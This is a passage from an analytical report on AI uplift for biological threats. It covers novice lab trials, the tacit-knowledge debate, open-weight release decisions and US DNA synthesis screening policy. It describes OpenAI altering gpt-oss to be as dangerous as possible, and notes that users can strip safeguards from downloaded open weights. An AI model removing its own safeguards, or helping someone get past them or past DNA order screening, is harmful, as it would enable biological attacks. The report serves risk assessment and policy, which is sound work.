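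The recount also weakens one of the more encouraging findings for AI, that the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps. A participant can be recorded as completing a step with the wrong DNA in the tube, so step counts measure progress only if each step has been checked.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse. They therefore expect that future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable but untested, because nobody has published a repeat of the laboratory work with newer models. A novice with a better model would still have to ask for help at the right moment, follow the answer and do the work by hand. Some would also reach later stages that few people reached in 2025, where the newer models may make mistakes that nobody has yet recorded.

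### Other hands-on evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in December 2025, is much smaller. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that predates the Active Site trial. The other five had only the internet.

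On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the procedure. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three. Measured as a ratio, uplift fell from 3.0 after one attempt to 1.3 after two, with the same people and model. Neither ratio is reliable with only ten participants. If four of them were going to succeed the first time with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

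The study's observations are more useful than its totals. While preparing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when they switched to o1 and had it search the web at length before answering, although users then complained that the answers were too long. The researchers concluded that studies like this should record in detail how people use AI, since they will rarely be large enough for statistical significance. Active Site's trial supports this conclusion, because it was fifteen times as large and still too small, and its notebooks and chat logs were more informative than its main result.

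The UK AI Security Institute has reached a more worrying conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its statement that, in internal studies, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This is hard to compare with the other results because it doesn't include a success rate for people without AI, and some of Active Site's novices succeeded without it. The institute did include a comparison for a written task in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, where non-experts with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure than those without it (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Written and on-screen tests have generally found large effects, while tests of physical laboratory work have found small or uncertain ones.

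### The dispute over tacit knowledge

One explanation for that gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* makes this case from the history of weapons programmes. A Soviet factory in Kazakhstan received extensive written procedures and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff were professionals with state support, yet they could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. They also had to adapt the process to local conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some know-how belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and that novices cannot tell whether an AI system's advice is correct.

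Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. By their estimate, a person can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks or months, but diagnosing an undocumented problem takes years of experience. They think the simplest ways to cause harm need only the easier skills, which students and amateurs acquire all the time, and that lack of experience is therefore a weak safeguard. Their article came out nine days before the reanalysis. Both works are from SecureBio and Mak contributed to both, so they should not count as independent support for each other.

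Active Site's results support Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded, though the researchers had expected novices to struggle. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so videos can evidently teach some know-how that is hard to put into words.

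The reanalysis also confirms part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. An expert would probably have noticed that the DNA was wrong, but 27 novices used it in the lab. Being unable to check advice only stops people when the advice is bad, though, so this obstacle shrinks if models make fewer mistakes, even if novices know no more. Her historical argument doesn't depend on model quality in the same way. It concerns combining many stages of work over years, which the trial didn't test because participants practised separate tasks and never combined them.

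So it is no longer safe to cite the trial as proof that a lack of hands-on skill will keep holding novices back. In DNA assembly, bad choices stopped more people than bench work did. Of the 60, 31 chose something that could not work, and 17 chose well but still failed. There is no comparable breakdown for producing the virus, which most participants also failed to do. Trained scientists also seem to get less help from AI at the bench than in their other work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This is some evidence that physical work remains slow even for people who can recognize a wrong answer, though slowness is a weaker barrier than being unable to do the work at all.

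### How long an uplift result stays valid

Active Site calls its trial a "snapshot" of mid-2025, though the models available to participants changed late in the trial. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), recalls that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and the reanalysis appeared almost nine months after that. By then there was evidence that one cause of the trial's result had largely disappeared.

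Changing only the model can considerably alter measured performance. In a pilot on a programming task, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The model can do most of the work itself in software, so a laboratory trial would probably show a smaller change.

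Users' skill with AI can change too. Participants in the 2025 trial had four hours of training in the use of AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong in an experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the screen-based study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate, also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. People who learn to use the same models well should therefore get more out of them. Practice doesn't always help, since participants who used AI more in Active Site's trial were no more successful at growing cells. But if newer models respond better to poor questions, as the reanalysis suggests, users will need less skill. The METR researcher also points out that outside developers may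 take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so uplift can grow after release even if the model stays the same.

Equipment was the only thing the trial held constant, and figures from the reanalysis show why that matters. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 12 succeeded. If everyone had made the correct choices, about 25 might have succeeded, as calculated above. If a machine had done the bench work perfectly but the choices had stayed the same, 29 would have succeeded. With both improvements, all 60 would have. No real machine or model is that good, and people without AI could use the machine too. But an evaluator who tested only the better model or only the better machine would see roughly a doubling and could miss the fivefold increase from the two together.

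Results that show little uplift go out of date faster than results that show a lot. If AI had clearly helped novices in 2025, it would be reasonable to assume that later models help at least as much, unless the baseline had improved too. But when one model fails to help, the next may succeed. The trial can support a judgement about mid-2025 models used by beginners with ordinary equipment, but it is weak evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only slow change. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They didn't have the reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect more.

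The internet group's result may stay useful for longer. It measures how well novices did in 2025 without AI, which experts had disagreed about widely and which is getting harder to measure. Anyone could use it as a pre-AI baseline for a future model, provided that the tasks and the laboratory stay the same.

The METR researcher proposes running trials like this about twice a year and relying on quicker automated tests in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, but the researcher thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. Six months is a sensible interval given how quickly the 2025 result became outdated, though a trial that took as long to publish as this one would already be out of date when it appeared. The proposal also assumes that a developer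 can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, so it does not work for open-weight models.

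## Decisions to release open-weight models

If new technology, such as a laboratory machine, makes a model's advice more dangerous, a company that hosts its own model can block some questions, limit who uses the model or shut it down. The company can't do any of this to an open-weight model once people have downloaded its parameters, or weights.

In the hypothetical two-stage project described earlier, an AI system added one success per hundred attempts with today's equipment and ten with better equipment. A company hosting that system could restrict its use when the better equipment went on sale, but a company that had published the weights could not. It would have accepted the larger increase at release, perhaps without ever estimating it.

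### Why a release is permanent

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model but cannot revoke existing copies. Such a request may not stop distribution. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in March 2023, but the model soon leaked. Developers also can't see how people use a model on their own computers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

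*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that a company that waits can still release a model's weights later, but it can't reverse the release. The framework was written for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. It warns that a model's risk can change with its surroundings even if its capabilities stay the same, and concludes that closer scrutiny should begin at a lower level of capability for an open release than for a hosted one.

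Kapoor and colleagues describe how people used open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so better safeguards on future models will not stop people from misusing the old ones. A person can also keep an open language model and use it once better laboratory equipment is available.

The largest language models usually need data-centre hardware, which gives cloud companies some control because they can refuse to host a model. Once a developer has published the weights, export rules can work only at certain chokepoints, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But the hardware obstacle doesn't last long. The research organization Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best models from a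 year earlier or less, according to its *Open-weight models*.

### The case for judging by present evidence

Kapoor and 24 colleagues accept that release is irreversible, but they ask critics for evidence of how much an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. They propose that an analyst first describe the threat, then the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst would then present evidence of the added risk, assess how easy it is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

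Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They did not call those six wrong, only insufficient by themselves to show that open models increase risk. On biological weapons, they noted that an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet, and attackers may lack other things more than information. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images.

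Restricting a model's weights also has immediate drawbacks, which a possible harm in 2030 must outweigh to justify the restriction. Scientists need the weights for some kinds of safety research, and they cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model that its owner has retired. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone. Open weights also give more people a say in what a model may do.

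Kapoor and colleagues allow analysts to look ahead. They accept comparisons with hypothetical baselines, ask how defences will evolve, and list forecasts of model capabilities and running costs among the assumptions an analyst should state. A forecast of cheaper DNA synthesis would fit on the same list. They concede that their framework cannot settle a release decision, because it has no method for weighing benefits against risks and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

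Requiring those who favour restrictions to prove added risk first is reasonable if a mistake can be corrected. With open weights, the proof may come too late to act on. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which also favoured judging by evidence, acknowledged in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that evidence to justify restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released".

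### What NTIA asked the government to watch

NTIA wrote the report on President Biden's orders, after receiving 332 public comments. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, while monitoring the risks and preparing to act. It argued that restrictions would hinder research that could supply the missing evidence, and might push investment and talent to other countries.

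NTIA counted a future model's risk as marginal only if it went beyond the risk from weights already public, so its baseline was post-AI. It chose this baseline because no restriction can remove what people already have. But NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

NTIA wanted the government to test the best closed models so that it would have evidence before open models reached similar abilities, which was likely to happen within months or years. It called this delay the "policymaking runway" and asked officials to measure it. It also wanted a list of specific risks, each with indicators, thresholds and possible responses. One suggested indicator was the availability of physical materials that someone could combine with AI to create a threat.

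An appendix illustrates how this might work for weapons. The columns in the table below show the least training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, and the rows show the source of the materials. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, and "materials" means restricting specific materials. "Any" adds a third option, tighter control over customers who customize closed models.

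| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any | Any | Any | Materials or customization |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any | Any | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any | Any | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

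Suppose a model lets people with a master's degree make some weapon, but only with materials from a heavily regulated supplier. The grid gives "do nothing". If a lightly regulated supplier starts selling the same materials, the government should consider restricting either models or materials, even though the model has not changed. If people already have the weights, the government can no longer restrict that model and can only restrict the materials.

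NTIA offered the grid as an example of a process and did not recommend its particular thresholds. The grid is still more specific than Anthropic's list of things to monitor, which did not specify how large a change would require a review. It also shows that a trigger can include an enabling technology without anyone forecasting when that technology will arrive.

### What became of the advice

The government did not restrict open weights, and it carried out part of the monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is in the same department as NTIA, has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the leading US models, and in April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Such tests measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier, but they cannot replace tracking the supply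 of materials and equipment.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The timing was better than usual because a worrying result could still have influenced the release, if Moonshot AI had been willing to listen.

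The White House took a different approach in August 2026 by exempting open models from its plan for voluntary government review of advanced models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the review covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and open-weight models might be added later if their abilities jump. The details remain uncertain because the administration had still not published the framework in October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

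Reviewing only closed models fits NTIA's idea of using them as an early warning. But the companies that own those models could correct them after release even without a review. The warning is useful for open models only if someone acts on it before an open model catches up, and exempting open models from review removes one opportunity to act.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little if users can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) instead tested versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had altered to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could achieve.

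Their baseline was the set of models "presently accessible". In biology, they compared the altered gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. Against the open models, it was about level with the best on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and clearly ahead at troubleshooting. On written questions about creating biological threats, it was indistinguishable from all three. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, one of the open models. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3.

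OpenAI did not alter the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk small and their measurements noisy. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

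gpt-oss added little to existing models, but those models were already strong. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the tacit knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk too, since a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. Their own assessment partly guarded against this because it also relied on o3 being below OpenAI's "High" level, which the company defined by comparison with the tools of 2021.

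The study measured what gpt-oss added in August 2025 and considered later tools only in passing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that better software around the model, specialized programs or combinations with other models might have raised its scores. They also thought that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and they called for investment in society's resilience to biological threats. They did not discuss cheaper DNA synthesis, new laboratory equipment or how long people would keep using the weights.

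### Whether later models will make today's irrelevant

There is a good argument that this omission hardly matters. By the time cheaper tools arrive, attackers will be using better open models, so today's release will add little, however dangerous the new tools are.

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones, while all other open models are four months behind. If a new machine goes on sale in three years, other open models will have caught up with the release 32 months earlier, so withholding the model would not keep its abilities from anyone who buys the machine. If the machine goes on sale in three months, the released model will still be the best one available without a company's safeguards, so withholding it could matter. The gap between open and closed models largely determines how far off a tool must be for withholding a model to make little difference.

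Using an index of general capability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a larger gap on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers can prepare for public ones.

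| Measurement | Type of ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
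| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 months |

All of these estimates are under a year. Laboratory technology usually takes longer than that to change, so the measurements support the argument for most future tools. They also suggest that before a particular release, a developer needs to consider the tools likely to go on sale within about a year, which would cover even the longest estimate.

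### What the argument assumes

None of these measurements concerns biology specifically, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. OpenAI's study provides limited evidence on biology. The altered gpt-oss roughly matched o3, which had come out less than four months earlier, but o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable model in biology by then, so gpt-oss was further behind the frontier than this comparison suggests. AISI also declines to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

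The measured gap between open and closed models also differs from the time that other open models would need to catch up with a particular release. The developer of the best open model cannot use the gap to estimate that time, because its own release has narrowed the gap. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model in AISI's tests when it came out in June 2026. On the shorter tasks it matched a closed model from February, a gap of four months. The other open model that AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a closed model from November 2025, so without GLM-5.2 the gap in June would have been about seven months.

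The argument also assumes that companies will keep releasing better weights. Meta and Alibaba built reputations on open models, but Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through their owners' services. If the leading open developers all stopped, perhaps because governments intervened or because they wanted to charge for access, the last open model would remain the best one for years. A machine that arrived three years later would then make that release more dangerous. Rules against open release would reduce future risk most in this case, so a government considering them cannot assume that open models will keep improving whatever it decides.

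Each company's prediction also depends on what the others do. If every developer releases its model because it expects the others to, all the predictions come true, and the models' abilities become freely available sooner than if the developers had waited. Future open models are a fair baseline for a single company that cannot influence its rivals, but a poor one for a government or group of companies deciding whether those models should exist.

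### Earlier access and more practice

Releasing an open-weight model gives people its abilities earlier, even if better models will replace it. They can use the extra time to learn how to question the model, build software around it and practise in the laboratory. They are then ready to use a new machine when it goes on sale, and they can switch to a newer model and keep most of what they have learned.

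The head start can be no longer than the time other open models take to catch up. If they would catch up in four months and the machine is three years away, the release gives an attacker 36 months of practice instead of 32, which hardly matters. If the machine is six months away, the attacker gets six months instead of two. Jia and colleagues estimated that people need weeks or months to learn to follow a laboratory procedure reliably, so four extra months could be enough to make an unprepared user competent. An attacker could get some of that practice without any open model, since many novices in the Active Site trial learned basic skills from videos.

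Defenders get earlier access as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Defenders against biological attacks probably face the same problem, since their defences include vaccines and public health measures that take months or years to prepare.

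AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A short gap suggests that one release adds little, but also that defenders have little time left to prepare, and an open-weight release at the frontier would end that time.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that developers record these judgements in a release memorandum. They would state the period it covers, estimate how likely each group of attackers and defenders is to get access with and without the release, and define what would reopen the decision, such as a new machine. Reopening the decision could lead the developer to withhold the next model, or the government to control the machine, though it would not bring back the released weights.

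## Benchtop DNA synthesizers and the screening of DNA orders

Even if a government cannot recall an AI model, it can regulate the things the model's users have to buy. Of these, governments have done the most work on synthetic DNA. US guidance on screening DNA orders dates from 2010, and officials have since had to adapt it to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Forecasters have also published expected dates, prices and sales for better versions of these machines, so an evaluator who wanted to take future technology into account would have some numbers to start from.

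### How suppliers check an order

A biologist who needs a particular piece of DNA usually uploads its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to the website of a supplier, which makes the molecule and mails it. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites a company that quoted $7,500 and 40 business days for about 12,000 letters. Making a virus's genetic material from scratch cost scientists $300,000 in 2002, and the equivalent material would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

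Before shipping, a supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare each ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which scientists have linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is, for instance through publications, institutional affiliations and sanctions lists. If something looks wrong, staff can ask what the DNA is for, refuse the order or report it.

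Checking sequences with software is cheap, and some tools are free. Checking customers takes more labour, though IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer with no loss of accuracy. Screening tools don't always flag the same sequences as dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts et al., 2025) traced the disagreements to the tools' different methods and their makers' different definitions of a sequence of concern. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that software makers have upgraded their tools to handle sequences redesigned by AI.

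Screening DNA orders works because somebody other than the buyer makes the DNA. A laboratory buys a benchtop synthesizer once, then loads it with chemicals and enters whatever sequence it needs. The manufacturer can check the customer at the time of sale, but it can't know which sequences people will make on the machine over the following years or who will be working in the laboratory by then. To screen each sequence, the machine has to run the check itself or wait for approval from a screening service.

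Manufacturers and customers have disagreed about whether benchtop synthesizers should screen online or offline. Some customers don't want to connect the machine to the internet, because hackers might steal commercially valuable sequences, and some secure laboratories have no internet connection. But a machine that screens offline uses a database that goes out of date, and nobody outside the laboratory learns when it blocks a job. IFP's 2024 report describes a compromise that the screening organization SecureDNA has already put on benchtop devices. The user sends the sequence to a screening server from another computer, receives a digital certificate for that sequence, and carries the certificate to the offline machine on a hardware token.

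### Forecasts for benchtop machines

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* in 2023. The report predicted that a new generation of benchtop synthesizers would "soon" make it easier for users to print DNA in their own laboratories, and might disrupt a market in which central suppliers made nearly all synthetic DNA. In a news article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, co-author Jaime Yassif warned that benchtop synthesis could upend the voluntary screening system.

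IFP's forecasts of December 2024 can be checked against a calendar, unlike "soon". Its researchers reviewed the literature, talked to more than a dozen people who work in DNA synthesis, and then questioned professional forecasters from Metaculus, a platform that ranks forecasters by their record. The answers combine many people's estimates, and the last column shows the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Lengths are in base pairs, the paired letters of double-stranded DNA.

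| Question | Central forecast | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First machine on sale that makes 5,000 base pairs | September 2028 | August 2027 – May 2030 |
| First machine on sale that makes 10,000 base pairs | July 2030 | July 2028 – January 2033 |
| Cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine in 2030 (2024 dollars) | $190,000 | $112,000 – $298,000 |
| Machines sold worldwide by 2030 that make 1,000 base pairs | 92 | 17 – 297 |
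| Machines sold worldwide by 2030 that make 5,000 base pairs | 54 | 11 – 172 |

These ranges are wide and cover only half of the probability. The forecasters saw about a one-in-four chance that the first 5,000-base-pair machine would arrive before August 2027, and about the same chance that it would arrive after May 2030. The upper sales figure for such machines is almost 16 times the lower one.

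They also predicted a large improvement in the machines. The most capable synthesizer on sale in 2024, DNA Script's SYNTAX STX-200, cost $292,000 and reliably made sequences of up to 120 letters. Their central forecast is a machine that makes sequences about 40 times as long for two thirds of the price. Two companies, Evonetix and Switchback Systems, claimed they could make gene-length DNA on a benchtop device, but had not announced a release date or a price.

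The forecasters' main doubt was about demand. One of them thought that the basic technology already existed, but that most laboratories could easily buy shorter pieces and join them. Central suppliers sell close to cost, sometimes below it, and can adopt the same technical improvements as the makers of benchtop machines. A benchtop machine might cost $190,000 before any chemicals, which would buy about 25 orders of 12,000 letters at the price quoted above. Benchtop machines offer speed and privacy, but it is hard to say how many customers would pay that much for those advantages.

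There is little sign so far that the jump has happened. In 2026 DNA Script was still selling SYNTAX, which SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* describes as a way to make single-stranded DNA in-house. In June 2026 IFP still regarded gene-length DNA as a specialist product that nobody could easily replicate at home. This doesn't count against the forecasts, because their range starts in August 2027, and it will be hard to call them wrong before about 2030.

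An evaluator using these numbers would need to separate the date of the first sale from the date when many people have access. If 54 machines have been sold worldwide by 2030, at $190,000 each, an ordinary novice won't have one. Testing novices as though they did would exaggerate the danger from most users, though perhaps not from the few who work in a laboratory that owns one. For open-weight models, where the tools of the next year or so matter most, the forecasts imply something like a one-in-four chance that a model released in December 2026 will still be near the open frontier when the first 5,000-base-pair machine goes on sale. That chance is high enough to mention in a release decision, but it seems a weak reason to withhold a model, given how few machines the forecasters expect.

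### From the 2010 guidance to the 2024 framework

In November 2009, the US Department of Health and Human Services published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), which was meant to reduce the risk that people with ill intent would exploit commercial DNA synthesis. The final version followed in 2010. The guidance was voluntary and addressed companies that made double-stranded DNA to order. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the industry turned it into its own standards and updated those in 2017, while the government did not finish revising its guidance until 2023.

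By then, benchtop equipment had become "increasingly common in modern laboratories", which the Federal Register (2023) notice listed among the reasons for the revision. The new guidance covered all synthetic nucleic acids, including DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers. It asked manufacturers to screen people who buy a synthesizer or its proprietary chemicals, make users identify themselves before producing a sequence of concern, log what the machine makes, and track the machine when it changes hands. HHS (2023) also wanted screening to cover more sequences as scientists learned which ones are harmful, but it set no deadline for this.

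So the government took 13 years to catch up with a technology that was developing publicly. The delay probably did little harm, because the machines at the time could make only short sequences. A similar delay after 2028 might do more harm if the forecasts are roughly right.

In April 2024, under an executive order of President Biden, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a framework that made much of the guidance a condition of federal research funding. Suppliers and manufacturers would declare publicly, or to their customers and the funding agency, that they followed the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) explains that the makers of benchtop machines were also to report suspicious orders and maintain cybersecurity. From 26 April 2025, federally funded scientists would probably have to check that their supplier complied,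 according to the center's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

Under the framework, suppliers were at first to screen every stretch of 200 nucleotides (single letters) in an order. Stricter requirements would take effect on 13 October 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Providers*, 2025), exactly three years after the notice of the revised guidance. Officials chose a standard and a date, which gave suppliers time to prepare, and didn't have to predict what machines or software would exist by then.

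### Which dates held

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of the framework. His executive order called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, so it criticised the framework more for being too weak than for being too strict. But it revoked the existing funding requirement before a replacement was ready. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the path forward at that point as uncertain.

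The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, which was 15 months after the order's own deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| Date | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2025 | Federally funded buyers use suppliers that follow the 2024 framework | The date arrived, but the May order countermanded the requirement within weeks |
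| August 2025 | A revised framework | The White House missed the deadline by 15 months |
| 13 October 2026 | Stricter screening under the 2024 framework | It appears to have lapsed, 23 days before the replacement came out |
| October 2027 | The new policy in full force | Pending |

The voluntary 2023 guidance stayed in place throughout, and many suppliers kept screening. But none of the dates the government announced for a binding requirement led to a lasting one. An AI developer assessing its model in 2024 against the world of late 2026 could reasonably have assumed that federally funded laboratories would by then be buying from suppliers under stricter screening rules, because an official document gave the date. That mistake would have made the model look safer than it was.

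Evaluators who count future technology have to forecast new protections as well as new dangers, though people who argue for counting it usually focus on the dangers. In this case, the published schedule for the protections was unreliable. It may have been less reliable than the technical forecasts, but the dates in those forecasts haven't passed yet.

### The policy of November 2026

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a NIST-verified screening service, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework asked for three years of records, or eight if that was not an undue burden. The 50-nucleotide threshold is low enough to cover the longest sequences that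 SYNTAX could make in 2024. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The largest change is from relying on suppliers' own declarations to verification by NIST, a contrast drawn in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance. NTI adds that NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners. Much of that work is still to come, and NIST's new duties depend on the availability of funding. NIST already has a programme to improve screening standards with outside partners, which it describes in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*.

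The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers. The new policy also covers their use, requiring a verified screener to authorize each job before a new machine runs it. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST verifies. The rule applies whether a machine makes DNA 120 letters long or 10,000, so officials don't need to know when machines that make longer DNA will arrive. Export controls, by contrast, depend on length. The US control list and the list of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on chemical and biological equipment, include only synthesizers designed to make DNA longer than 1,500 base pairs. In 2024, IFP described these controls as the only laws that applied to benchtop synthesizers. They don't affect domestic sales, and someone has to decide whether each new machine exceeds that length.

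The policy's timing looks fortunate, because its phases take 340 days and the last falls in October 2027, eleven months before the central forecast for the first 5,000-base-pair machine. 王 (2026), relaying a report from the journal *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, writes that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that people could misuse them. The exemption leaves a much smaller gap while the exempt machines can make only short sequences than it would if manufacturers had already sold several hundred capable ones, which is a good reason to regulate new machines before capable ones go on sale.

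The government has promised to review the policy at least every four years. A review in November 2030 would come after the dates that the central forecasts give for both the 5,000- and the 10,000-base-pair machine. This delay matters less than it would if the policy had a length limit, but the machines might still raise problems that nobody thought of in 2026. The policy is also an executive document, so a later administration can change it, as happened to the previous policy.
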